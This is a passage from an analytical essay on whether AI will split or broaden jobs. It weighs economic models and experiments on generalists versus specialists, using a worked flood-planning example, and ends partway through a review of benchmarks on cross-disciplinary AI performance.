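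But the earnings figures don't show that any particular agent got a rise. If the lowest-paid agents left, the average would have gone up even without any pay rises. And fewer than four jobs remain for every ten at the peak, so the strong part of the job was far too small to support everyone who once did all of it.

Garicano also contrasts accountants with bookkeeping clerks. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94 per cent chance that machines would replace accountants and auditors. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, and official projections show their number growing by 5 per cent by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks falls by 6 per cent. Recording transactions is easy to separate from other work, whereas an accountant has to interpret tax law for a particular client and sign the audit. These projections could turn out to be as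 wrong as the 94 per cent estimate. Both occupations belong to the same discipline, so breadth of knowledge does little to explain the difference between them.

### What makes a bundle strong

Garicano names three traits that make the tasks in a job expensive to separate, starting with unpredictable demand. If a firm can't tell in advance what a customer will need, it can't send each task to the right worker or machine. A call about a minor bug may turn out to be about a serious problem with the customer's account. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a leading customer service firm in Hangzhou that has used a specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needs people to recognise what customers leave unsaid and to avoid exchanges that end up on social media. A senior manager there said that separating this work from routine calls would require "frequent switches between the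 AI and human modes" and cost too much.

That is one manager's view of one system, and it depends on AI being unable to handle the delicate part of a call. If AI could do that too, there would be nothing to switch to. Unpredictability also does little to protect work that is easy once the customer has explained the problem. *May Your Job Be Messy*, the journalist Coy's account of a talk by Garicano, gives the example of a receptionist. Every visitor wants something different, but a kiosk may still replace the receptionist because the job requires little difficult thinking.

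Tasks can also belong together because doing one makes a person better at another. Garicano's example is a radiologist, who reads a scan better after speaking with the patient and reviewing the clinical record. The last reason to keep tasks together is that each one's contribution to a shared output can be hard to measure. When AI drafts a document and a person finishes it, the employer may not be able to tell which of them caused a mistake, which makes it harder to decide who is liable.

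Radiologists have become the standard example of a strong bundle because of a failed forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that "people should stop training radiologists now". Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* points out that he was not wrong about the technology. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator, including some that spot possible tumours and draft reports. Yet the college calls the shortage of radiologists a "crisis", and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month.

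Garicano's explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans, including talking to patients, consulting surgeons and deciding hard cases. This is plausible, but the shortage alone doesn't prove it. An ageing population needs more scans, so hospitals might be short of radiologists even if the bundle were weak. Comparing radiologists who mostly read scans with those who spend more time with patients and surgeons would provide better evidence. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans for blood clots after AI arrived, which suggests that reading scans may need fewer people. An AI model that receives the clinical record along with the image may also read the scan better.

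The flood-planning lead's job has all three traits. A resident may mention at a meeting that water comes up through the drains before the river overflows, and the lead then knows to change the river model. Nobody can know whether the next question will be about law or hydrology. If the finished scheme does not work, the council may struggle to tell whether the forecast, the budget or the consultation caused the failure.

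But a job can span disciplines without having any of these traits. A museum employee might keep the accounts and translate labels, for example. Neither task improves the other, and AI could easily take over either. So in this model, interdisciplinary work is safe only to the extent that the fields depend on one another from case to case, and the tasks of a specialist such as a tax lawyer may be just as interdependent.

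Garicano, Li and Wu develop the argument for general readers in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026). *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of the talk that Coy watched, explains the book's central idea, the autonomy threshold, which is the level of ability at which AI can complete work alone. Below it, AI complements people, as cruise control helps a driver, and above it AI replaces them. The threshold is higher for messy jobs, which bundle many tasks or depend on relationships. Jobs made of clean tasks whose results are easy to verify are at one end of the range, and AI crosses the threshold for them quickly. Jobs that rest on authority are at the other end. Garicano places most careers in between, because they combine thinking with social or physical work. He acknowledges that there is little good research on which bundles will survive, but he expects the survivors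 to combine high cognitive and social skills.

### When automation splits or widens a job

Garicano, Li and Wu start with a given job and ask whether AI will break it up. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, also asks how firms decide where one job ends and the next begins. In his model, tasks differ in the expertise they require, and a job pays the rate for its most expert task, so a firm that gives simple work to an expert pays expert wages for it. If the firm gives that work to a lower-paid worker, whoever receives the result has to reconstruct what that worker did. Firms draw the boundaries between jobs where the extra wages balance the extra work of reconstruction.

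Suppose the flood-planning lead costs £50 an hour, an assistant costs £20, and sorting residents' comments takes either of them five hours. The sorting costs £250 if the lead does it and £100 if the assistant does. But if the lead then needs four hours to understand what the comments mean for the plan, the assistant's option costs £300 in total, so the council leaves the sorting with the lead. Now suppose an AI tool explains the assistant's results well enough to cut those four hours to one. The total falls to £150, and the council gives the sorting to the assistant. Gans shows that AI can move tasks between jobs in this way without automating any of them.

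When AI takes over a task, the effect on the job depends on what the AI's operator needs to know. If the AI has standardised interfaces, so that anyone can give it work and use the results, the job splits and its remaining tasks can go to different people. If the AI only works well for someone who knows the case, that person keeps operating it, and their job can widen to include neighbouring tasks. Gans derives this widening only for jobs in the middle of the expertise ranking, and only while the number of jobs stays the same. It doesn't apply to the lead, who does the most expert work.

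The lead's job may also be protected because the lead can use AI to take over the assistant's work. Suppose AI becomes able to sort residents' comments, but somebody who knows the flood plan has to specify what to look for and read the results. The lead can do that in an hour for £50, while the old arrangement cost £150. If the AI costs less than the £100 difference, the council no longer needs the assistant for this work. Gans likewise finds that bundling tasks can preserve the top job while firms eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task.

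Over time this could make generalists scarcer. Coy reports Garicano's view that junior employees have always done dull work in exchange for training, and that they have nothing to trade once AI does that work for almost nothing. Someone who needs fifteen years to become competent in four fields depends heavily on such training. The current leads could keep their jobs while the council finds it increasingly hard to replace them.

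Firms can also combine the tasks that remain after automation in new ways. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where a radiologist reads scans and advises other physicians, while a technical employee oversees the software. Once AI reads the scans, the hospital could create one broad clinical job that combines advising physicians with overseeing the AI, or it could give each task to a specialist. This choice affects whether the hospital rewards people who can do both tasks or people who are particularly good at one. A skill that barely affected pay before can become the main one that determines it.

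Gans's model therefore gives no general prediction for jobs that span disciplines. Such jobs should be more likely to stay whole where using AI well requires knowledge of the whole case, and to be split where any competent person can use it. The flood-planning lead, for example, is likely to keep the river model if running it requires knowledge of the drains, but a lower-paid employee could run it if it takes standard data and produces a standard map.

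### Chains of steps

In Demirer and colleagues' model of AI chains, the order of the work is decisive because a person checks only the last of several consecutive AI steps. The flood-planning lead's job, for example, includes three steps: costing a scheme (A), checking it against planning law (B) and drafting the application (C). AI can do them at costs of 2, 6 and 2. A person can do the legal check for 4 but would take far too long over the other two. A person must also check each unbroken run of AI steps, at a cost of 3.

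| Arrangement | Cost of the steps | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does A, B and C | 2 + 6 + 2 | 3 | 13 |
| AI does A and C, a person does B in between | 2 + 4 + 2 | 3 + 3 | 14 |
| AI does A and C, a person does B at the end | 2 + 2 + 4 | 3 | 11 |

The person does the legal check (B) more cheaply than the AI, but giving the person this middle step splits the AI's work into two runs and adds a second round of checking, so the council automates it. The person would keep the legal check if it could wait until the end, or if checking the AI's work cost less than 2.

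The model counts only human time, though Demirer and colleagues note that charging for each AI step would not change the logic. AI sometimes fails, so a person checks the final result and has AI try again until it succeeds. The expected human time for a chain is the time for one check divided by the probability that AI gets every step right. In one of their examples, AI succeeds at three steps 95, 30 and 90 per cent of the time, and checking the end of the chain takes 4 units of time. The probability of getting all three right is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26 per cent, so the chain needs nearly four attempts on average and takes 15.6 units. Giving each step to the person or AI, whichever is better at it, takes 35.4 units, so the firm lets AI do all three steps, including the one at which it fails 70 per cent of the time.

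The same reasoning implies that work is harder to automate when the steps AI does well are scattered. In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background research, slides and examples in one block of preparation, which AI can take over as a chain. A tutor does similar work between questions to the student, so AI has fewer chances to work without interruption.

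The data support this only in part. Among 525 groups of business processes that practitioners had put in order, AI did less of the work where the steps it could do were more scattered, even at the same level of exposure. Across 872 occupations in O\*NET, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had to guess the order of the tasks, but scattering could also matter less outside standard business processes. AI chains in the O\*NET data averaged only 1.45 steps. The records of AI use behind that figure were published in 2025, so chains are probably longer now.

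A chain can run through several disciplines as easily as through one. In the model, the only human skill it requires is the ability to check the final result. A generalist is therefore at risk when AI can go from costs to law to drafting without a break. A job that alternates between office work and site visits or meetings is better protected, however many fields it covers.

But the assumption about checking is doubtful for interdisciplinary work. An accountant who reads a finished planning application may not notice that the AI misread a by-law. Demirer and colleagues' mechanism still works if longer chains take more time to check, as long as the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step separately. If finding a legal mistake takes as long as doing the legal check from scratch, the council gains nothing by including that step in the chain. If the check requires knowledge of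 costs, law and hydrology together, the flood-planning lead is a natural choice to do it.

### What happens if separation becomes cheap

All these explanations depend on the time and effort it takes to divide work, and AI may be reducing both. A colleague who takes over part of a flood plan has to read the file and ask questions, whereas an AI model can read the whole file in seconds and write a summary for whoever comes next. The council could then have AI do the hydrology, costing and law without needing one person to connect them.

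Garicano takes this objection seriously. According to Markus' Academy's summary of his talk, he said the real threat to workers is unbundling rather than automation as such. Becker and Murphy had observed that historians don't specialise in periods of just a few years, because events in one year depend on those before and after. Garicano imagined an expert on 13 May 1775, who would constantly have to consult the experts on 12 and 14 May. Coy explains that AI changes this because coordinating with it takes almost no effort. It can take tasks out of a job one at a time until little is left. If the tasks that required expertise are gone, many more people can do the rest, so pay falls.

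This can happen even when, as in the O-ring model, the last human task becomes more valuable. That task may matter more to the employer while more people become able to do it. Suppose the flood-planning lead's only remaining tasks are to meet residents and recommend a scheme. Few people can replace the lead if a good recommendation still requires an understanding of all four fields, but many council employees could if AI supplies that understanding and the lead only has to run the meeting.

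Easier coordination doesn't always make jobs narrower, though. *The Demand for Coordination*, a theoretical paper on how organisations assign tasks, concludes that easier communication often leads to less specialisation. Intensive communication works best when jobs are broad and employees have the discretion to adapt their work.

Demirer and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with three tasks that a firm can assign to one, two or three workers. A worker's hourly pay depends on all the skills the job requires, including those the worker isn't using. For example, a university pays a professor's full rate for wiping the board because calling someone else in during the lecture would cost more. A job's cost is the total skill its tasks require multiplied by the total time they take, including hand-offs. Task 1 requires 3 units of skill and 1 of time, task 2 requires 1 and 2, and task 3 requires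 2 and 2. Handing work over takes 3 units of time after task 1 and half a unit after task 2. The last column of the table adds a case in which AI reduces task 3 to a check that requires a quarter of a unit each of skill and time.

| Who does the tasks | Free hand-offs | Costly hand-offs | Costly hand-offs, AI does most of task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 9 | 18.5 | 14.6 |
| One worker for tasks 1 and 2, another for 3 | 16 | 18 | 14.1 |
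| One worker for task 1, another for 2 and 3 | 15 | 24 | 14.8 |
| One generalist | 30 | 30 | 13.8 |

When hand-offs are free, three specialists are by far the cheapest option. When hand-offs are costly, combining the first two tasks saves money. The generalist is cheapest only when AI has made the third task so easy that the firm pays almost nothing for the skill. AI can favour specialists by making hand-offs cheaper, or generalists by reducing the skill that each extra task requires. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Demirer and colleagues expected cheaper hand-offs to increase specialisation. By October they had concluded that AI could make jobs broader or narrower overall.

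Their model assumes that the skills needed for different tasks never overlap. This probably exaggerates how much a worker must learn to combine two branches of tax law, which share a lot of knowledge. The assumption is more realistic for hydrology and law, which share little, so employers could save the most by splitting jobs like the lead's if hand-offs become easier.

Some of the costs that keep jobs together may persist even with highly capable AI. Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, argues that people hold private information, such as how hard they are trying and what they intend, that greater intelligence cannot simply uncover. Workers also hide more of their knowledge when they learn that their employer will use it to train AI. Serôdio accepts that wage employment could become redundant if AI removed these obstacles, but he expects that to take a long time because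 firms would have to reorganise. Electricity took about forty years to raise productivity noticeably because factories had to be redesigned around it. His argument is a better reason to think bundled jobs will outlast others than to think they will survive indefinitely.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, provides early data on how clients combine tasks. It compares job postings that ask for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI's output, with all other postings. The AI-related postings averaged slightly more tasks, 3.35 compared with 3.19. Among postings with at least two tasks, 8.4 per cent of the task pairs in AI-related postings were ones that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI, compared with 2.4 per cent in other postings. Nearly all of these unusual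 pairs joined tasks that had each been common on their own.

This only loosely fits the idea that AI can broaden jobs. The most common kind of unusual pair combined an AI task with a traditional one, so Chin and colleagues warn against concluding that AI has broadly caused traditional tasks to recombine. A project that includes AI-generated video, editing and motion graphics involves several tasks, but hardly several disciplines. Freelance clients also mostly buy work that is easy to separate from other jobs, so the data are weak evidence about jobs whose tasks are hard to separate. The extra breadth brought little extra hourly pay. After adjusting for the type of work and the month, AI-related contracts involved about 41 per cent more hours in their first 90 days, but clients offered only about 1.5 per cent more per hour.

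## Whether AI raises the value of breadth or of depth

As knowledge grew, many professions became more specialized, including medicine in Becker and Murphy's account. AI could reverse this trend by giving everyone access to what specialists know, or continue it by making people with deep knowledge harder to do without.

### Why knowledge work specialised

The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that if knowledge accumulates, each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything new, which he calls the burden of knowledge. People can study longer or learn a narrower field. Either way, each person can do less alone, so they rely more on teams, and economic growth may suffer.

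The burden doesn't grow everywhere, because a discovery sometimes makes older knowledge unnecessary. AI may also lighten it by condensing what people would otherwise have to read. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI speeds up discovery when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant. In between, however, faster progress in AI can slow innovation, because AI filters out information that later proves valuable. For example, a flood-planning lead who reads only a summary of residents' letters might never learn about the water in the drains.

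People can also cope with the burden by asking someone who knows more. In 2000 Luis Garicano modelled firms as knowledge hierarchies, in which workers handle routine problems and pass the rest to an expert. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version in which problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, with every difficulty equally likely. Someone with knowledge z can solve every problem easier than z, which is a fraction z of all problems. Workers ask for help with the remaining 1 − z, and each request takes a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a problem. One expert can therefore support this many workers:

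n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

Suppose h is a tenth, the workers can solve half of all problems and the expert can solve 90 per cent. The expert can support 20 workers, and together they solve 18 problems in the time each worker takes to attempt one. If all 21 people worked alone, they would solve 10.9. The hierarchy solves more because the expert spends no time on problems the workers can solve.

### When expert answers become cheap

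Ide and Talamàs then add AI that can work alone or serve as either a worker or the expert. They assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, but too scarce to pursue every production opportunity. The rent for an AI system then equals what it could produce alone, so AI that solves half of all problems rents for half a unit of output.

Suppose the expert in the example supervises AI systems instead of people. If each system can solve half of all problems alone, the expert can support 20 of them. With that support they solve 18 problems and cost 10 in rent, which leaves 8 for the expert. If the AI improves to 80 per cent, the expert can support 50 systems, but only 5 is left after rent. At 89 per cent about 0.9 is left, which the expert could have earned alone, so the expert earns a premium only by knowing more than the AI.

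In the full model, AI with the knowledge of a pre-AI worker moves people from routine work into solving difficult problems, while AI with the knowledge of a pre-AI expert does the reverse. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases because they can direct AI as cheap labour. The least knowledgeable gain only if AI is advanced enough to give them better or cheaper help.

These results depend on how much computing power there is and what AI can do without people. If there is enough computing power to pursue every opportunity, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. If AI always needs a person for some ability it lacks, no one becomes unemployed, and workers receive all the gains.

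Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, also expect people to move to the work where they are furthest ahead of AI. In the short run, the most able people in their model specialise in the questions furthest from existing knowledge. Such a question can lie within a single discipline, so this doesn't necessarily favour generalists.

Ide and Talamàs's model ranks all knowledge on one scale, so it can't distinguish the flood-planning lead from the hydrologist. *The Turing Valley* (2024) allows for several kinds of knowledge, so a person and an AI system can combine their knowledge to solve problems neither could solve alone.

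Suppose, for example, that every flood scheme raises one problem in hydrology and one in law, and succeeds only if someone solves both. The lead can solve 70 per cent of the problems in each field. The hydrologist can solve 90 per cent in hydrology and 20 per cent in law, and a lawyer can solve 90 per cent in law. AI solves the easier problems in both fields, and people use it whenever they are stuck. The table gives the share of schemes that succeed.

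| Who works on the scheme | No AI | AI solves 60% in each field | AI solves 80% in each field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 36% | 64% |
| Lead | 49% | 49% | 64% |
| Hydrologist | 18% | 54% | 72% |
| Hydrologist and lawyer | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Without AI, the lead is far better than the hydrologist. Even mediocre AI puts the hydrologist ahead, because it fills the large gap in the hydrologist's legal knowledge and adds nothing to the lead's. By the time AI solves 80 per cent of problems, the lead adds nothing to what the AI can do alone. The hydrologist and lawyer together do best throughout, but their advantage shrinks as AI improves, and the council pays two salaries.

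The table is based on two doubtful assumptions, that AI fails only on difficult problems and that people know when to accept its answers. Breadth becomes more valuable if AI's failures are hard to predict, and depth becomes more valuable if people can't tell when AI is wrong.

### Why shifting gaps favour breadth

People often call AI's abilities "jagged" because AI can do one task well and fail at another that seems no harder. In an early experiment by Harvard Business School and Boston Consulting Group, AI raised productivity and accuracy on some tasks but lowered both on others of similar difficulty (Martinez and Mezitis, 2023, reporting in the Harvard Crimson).

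In *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, Noah Smith argues that firms also have to adapt as AI's weaknesses change. In 2025 a firm could judge software engineers by how well they wrote code, but in 2026 it has to judge them by how well they check and maintain code that AI has written. People who are good at one aren't always good at the other, so a firm that hires for the gaps in today's AI may have the wrong staff a year later. Smith recommends hiring people who keep learning what AI is good and bad at and do whatever it can't. He quotes the writer Cedric Savarese, who thinks such generalists should know AI well enough to notice when something is wrong and should defer to a specialist when the stakes are high.

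The result in the table reverses if AI's failures are unpredictable. Suppose AI still solves 60 per cent of problems, but fails on easy and difficult ones alike, and people recognise a correct answer when they see one. The lead and the AI both fail on only 12 per cent of the problems in each field (0.3 × 0.4), so 77 per cent of the lead's schemes succeed. The hydrologist and the AI solve 96 per cent of the problems in hydrology but only 68 per cent of those in law, so 65 per cent of the hydrologist's schemes succeed. AI helps the lead more than it did in the table because it now solves some of the problems the lead can't in both fields.

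How much a firm should pay for flexibility depends on how long each gap lasts. Suppose it takes three months to recruit a specialist, while a generalist already on the staff can do the work 60 per cent as well. If the gap lasts six months, the generalist does the equivalent of 3.6 months of specialist work, while the recruit does only three. If it lasts a year, the generalist does the equivalent of 7.2 months and the recruit does nine. The specialist is the better choice for any gap longer than seven and a half months.

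Smith's model for such a workforce is the Japanese salaryman. He acknowledges that moving staff between departments may not have been very efficient, that the lack of specialisation may have contributed to Japan's low white-collar productivity, and that salaryman jobs have been declining for years. He thinks this way of working could make sense now because AI would supply the expertise that salarymen lacked.

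He also expects generalists to stay with one employer for longer, because much of their value lies in knowing their colleagues and the company's systems. He sees a hint of this in the American labour market, where people are keeping their jobs and companies are hiring few workers. This is weak evidence, since firms and workers also behave this way when worried about the economy. Long service also isn't the same as breadth, because a tax lawyer who has spent twenty years at one company knows its people and systems too.

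Software engineers who commented on Smith's essay objected to his main example, saying that their job had always been to define and solve problems and that writing code was incidental. If they are right, the gap moved less than Smith suggests, and the same deep skill was valuable in both years. Smith limits his prediction to the near future and accepts that AI may eventually replace all human jobs.

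Research on scientists suggests that fast change doesn't always favour generalists. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) summarises earlier findings that the relative advantage of specialists and generalists depends on career stage and on how fast knowledge is advancing. It also cites evidence that deep expertise matters when knowledge is changing. This is compatible with Smith's argument if that argument is about changing tasks rather than changing knowledge within a field. Probably only a hydrologist can keep up when new results in hydrology appear every month, but someone who can switch between tasks is more useful to the council when the tasks it needs done keep changing.

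### Why fluent mistakes favour depth

Smith's generalist has to notice when AI is wrong, which may be difficult without specialist knowledge. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds AI that makes convincing mistakes to Garicano's hierarchy, and assumes that people can check its answers only in fields they know. If AI takes over the workers' tasks, firms hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who can catch mistakes without calling in an expert. If AI instead helps the workers, or takes over or speeds up part of the experts' work, firms can hire workers who know less. So even in a model where AI makes convincing mistakes, the value of depth in junior staff depends on how firms use AI.

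In the flood example, a generalist lead who can't recognise mistakes does worse with AI than without it. Suppose AI again fails unpredictably on 40 per cent of problems, but the lead now picks at random between their own answer and the AI's when only one is right. The lead then solves 65 per cent of the problems in each field and gets 42 per cent of schemes right, compared with 49 per cent without AI. A hydrologist who can always recognise the right answer in hydrology, and accepts whatever the AI says about law, gets 58 per cent of schemes right.

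Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested how far AI can help people do another profession's work. They recruited 78 employees of IG Group, a British financial technology firm. Twelve were web analysts, who write articles for the company's website. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who know what such articles are for but don't usually write them. The other 40 were software developers and data scientists, whose work is unrelated. Everyone first outlined an article and then wrote it, and the researchers chose at random who could use the company's AI tools. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

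| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

AI raised the technology specialists' outline scores by a full point, putting them ahead of analysts who worked without it. It made almost no difference to their article scores. Harvard Business Review gives 3.42 as their article score without AI, while *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives 3.42 as their score with AI, still about 13 per cent behind the other two groups. AI cut the average time for an outline from 63 minutes to 23, and for an article from 87 minutes to 22.

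In *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026) use the term "GenAI wall" for the point at which AI stops closing the gap between outsiders and specialists. They learned in interviews that the technology specialists had treated the articles like technical documentation. The specialists cut the AI's drafts too short for search engines and removed marketing language and calls to action because they didn't see the point of them. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing.

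If these edits made the drafts worse, IG might have done better to publish some of them unedited. That would support automating the articles and count only against letting the wrong people edit them. Scores for the unedited drafts would show which explanation is right.

The experiment is also small. If half of each group got AI, only six analysts used it, so the tiny difference between analysts and marketing specialists doesn't prove that they write equally well. The researchers designed the experiment in 2024. AI has improved a lot since then, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move.

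Still, the wall is better news for the flood-planning lead than it looks. The marketing specialists had never written such articles, but they caught up because they could judge a draft. Olga Pirog, who led IG's work on AI at the time, told Harvard Business Review that AI speeds up expertise "only if you are already in the neighborhood". Someone with a working knowledge of four fields is in the neighbourhood of all four, whereas the hydrologist may be as far from planning law as IG's developers were from marketing. The experiment suggests people need enough depth to judge AI's work, and the lead may well have that in several fields.

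### AI and work across functions

A larger experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble tested whether AI can replace a colleague from another department. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) ran one-day online workshops between May and July 2024 in which staff developed product ideas for their own business units. They randomly assigned each participant to work alone or in a pair of one researcher and one commercial employee, with or without AI.

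The published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 people. Experts who didn't know who had used AI scored the proposals. People who worked alone without AI were the baseline, and differences are measured in standard deviations of their scores. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations above the baseline, individuals with AI 0.37 and pairs with AI 0.39. An improvement of 0.37 would lift a typical proposal from the middle of the ranking to about the 64th percentile. Among people with AI, having a partner from the other department barely raised the average score.

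AI also removed the difference between the departments' ideas. Researchers working alone without AI proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed a similar mix, with no loss of quality. Employees who rarely developed products did about as well when working alone with AI as pairs that had an experienced member but no AI.

These results weaken the case for generalists whose main contribution is to connect departments, since a researcher with AI produced the balanced proposals that a generalist might have offered. But the participants wrote only early proposals, which resemble the outlines at IG more than the finished articles, and they didn't have to get a product approved by a regulator or manufactured. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved in the research, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

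People with AI were also worse at choosing between ideas. Everyone produced five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37 per cent for people and pairs with AI. The ideas that AI users picked were still better on average because all their ideas were better. If the same happened in flood planning, AI would give the council better schemes but make its staff slightly worse at choosing between them.

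Neither experiment compared generalists with specialists directly. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, does so among 316 employees of a European technology services firm. For three months, some of them used an AI assistant with access to the firm's own knowledge, while the others worked as usual. The assistant increased employees' importance as sources of knowledge for their colleagues more for specialists than for generalists. Generalists had the largest increase in the number of projects they carried out.

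This suggests that AI can raise the value of both breadth and depth. Generalists could do more themselves, and colleagues had more reason to turn to specialists. But the number of projects doesn't measure their quality, and three months is too short to see whether the firm would change whom it hires or whom it pays more.

### Depth and breadth in science

Science provides a longer record, because publications show what people have worked on and with whom. Nee and colleagues analysed 47,959 papers published between 2010 and 2025 in six fields, including medicine, engineering and the social sciences. Between 2010 and 2022, the average team grew by about 37 per cent while papers became slightly narrower. Their breadth fell by 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how far apart a paper's topics are, with topics in different fields counting as furthest apart. The works they cited covered as wide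 a range as before, or perhaps a little wider.

Nee and colleagues tested whether depth or breadth brings more recognition in a much smaller sample, randomly choosing one author per paper and reconstructing what that author had published before. Depth measures how much recent work an author had done in the paper's subfield, and breadth measures how varied the author's recent topics were. The comparison covers 959 authors whose sampled papers were published up to 2022, and it adjusts for career length, recent output and team size. Authors with one standard deviation more depth had an 8.2 per cent higher citation score. Those with one standard deviation more breadth had a 1.8 per cent higher score, with an uncertainty range from 4.7 per cent lower to 8.8 per cent higher.

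The 8.2 per cent increase applies to the citation score plus one, where a score of 1 is the average for similar papers of the same year and subfield. For an average paper, the sum rises from 2 to about 2.16, so the score itself rises by about 16 per cent. The estimate for depth is also quite uncertain, with a range from 1.9 to 14.9 per cent before this conversion.

The model predicts the highest citation score for generalists who also have depth, but most of their advantage comes from the depth. It predicts a score of 0.45 for authors who are narrow and shallow, 0.48 for those who are broad and shallow, 0.62 for those who are narrow and deep, and 0.67 for those who are both broad and deep.

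These citation results describe science before most researchers had generative AI, and they show only an association, so depth may not have caused the extra citations. Citations are also a poor guide to who keeps a job. For later years, Nee and colleagues compared the breadth of papers with what earlier trends predicted. Papers were narrower than predicted in four fields and broader in two, with no systematic shift after 2022. Across 83 subfields, those that had already worked more on AI changed no differently from the rest. Papers can take years to produce, so a change in how scientists work might not be visible in them yet.

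### A broad person or a broad team

A flood plan that covers hydrology, budgeting and law could come from one person who knows all three or from three people who know one each. Larger teams and narrower papers suggest that scientists have mostly relied on teams of specialists, though team size alone doesn't show whether the members come from different fields. If AI favours broad people, individuals' work should become more varied and teams should shrink or stop growing. If it favours broad teams, people should stay narrow and work with colleagues from more distant fields.

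Nee and colleagues found a small sign of the former. Authors' recent work was 0.033 broader on the 0-to-1 scale in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014, which is probably not due to chance. But when they compare only each author's last ten works, the difference falls to 0.017, which could be due to chance. Part of the apparent increase may therefore come from people publishing more. Teams in all six fields were also larger than in 2010–2014.

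An experiment could separate the two more clearly. The council could give the same flood problem to the lead with AI, the hydrologist with AI, a team of specialists with AI, and AI alone, and record the hours each spent. It would plant some mistakes that lie within one field, such as a misread by-law, and others that appear only when someone compares fields, such as a wall that is legal and affordable but makes the river model wrong. If the lead caught nearly as many mistakes as the team in less time, the council would have a good reason to employ a generalist. If the hydrologist with AI did as well as the lead, the lead's breadth would add little. If AI alone matched them all, neither breadth nor depth would help, at least on this problem.

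Such an experiment should also run for longer than a day, because colleagues learn over time what the others know. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) examines whether AI does this too, based on interviews with 14 people who regularly use it for knowledge work. AI took account of their expertise only temporarily, and they had to lead the interaction. A lawyer on a team might interrupt the hydrologist to say that a scheme needs a permit, but a hydrologist working with this kind of AI has to know enough to ask. That gives a generalist an advantage over a specialist when both work alone with AI. The advantage would shrink if AI remembered what its users know and raised problems they hadn't thought of.

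## How well AI systems combine knowledge from several disciplines

AI already has broad knowledge, so any lasting advantage the flood-planning lead has must come from integrative judgement. Tests can partly settle whether AI is bad at combining fields, and researchers ran several in 2026. The results are hard to interpret without distinguishing some abilities that people tend to lump together.

Few people doubt that current AI models can answer questions from each of four fields, such as what a by-law requires or how a river responds to a wall. The council could also give a model the river data, the budget, the by-laws and descriptions of three schemes, and ask which scheme satisfies every requirement. This takes reasoning across fields, but someone has already decided what the question is and which evidence bears on it. In the actual job, the lead has to work out both. The lead has to realise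 that a resident's remark about water in the drains undermines the river model, and may have to tell the council that it needs better drains when it wants a wall.

Tests that compare how AI models perform on single-field and multi-field problems mostly use set problems, because researchers can mark the answers. A model could do well on all of them and still be unable to do the job of an interdisciplinary project lead.

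### Scores on problems that cross fields

On average, AI models do somewhat worse when a problem draws on more than one field. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), Han, Zhang and colleagues tested 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Scientists wrote the questions from published papers and their own experiments. A model typically has to read a spectrum, a microscope image or a table of measurements and work out what can and can't be concluded from it. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, got 54.9 per cent right.

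The 28 models averaged 38.6 per cent on the 602 questions within one discipline and 32.0 per cent on the 514 that span two or three. Han and colleagues also divided the three disciplines into 17 subfields. The average was almost the same for questions in one subfield (39.5 per cent) and two (39.3 per cent), but clearly lower for three (32.7 per cent) and four (30.5 per cent). Questions with five subfields had the highest average, 42.1 per cent, but there were only nine of them, too few to mean much.

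A second test, *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), gave twelve AI agents that write and run their own code 90 research problems from papers in six sister journals of Nature, such as Nature Methods and Nature Machine Intelligence. For each problem, an agent received the paper's data but not its method, and had four hours to match the published result without web search. The score is the difference between the agent's result and the published one, divided by the published one. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.80 and the agent reaches 0.72, the score is −0.10.

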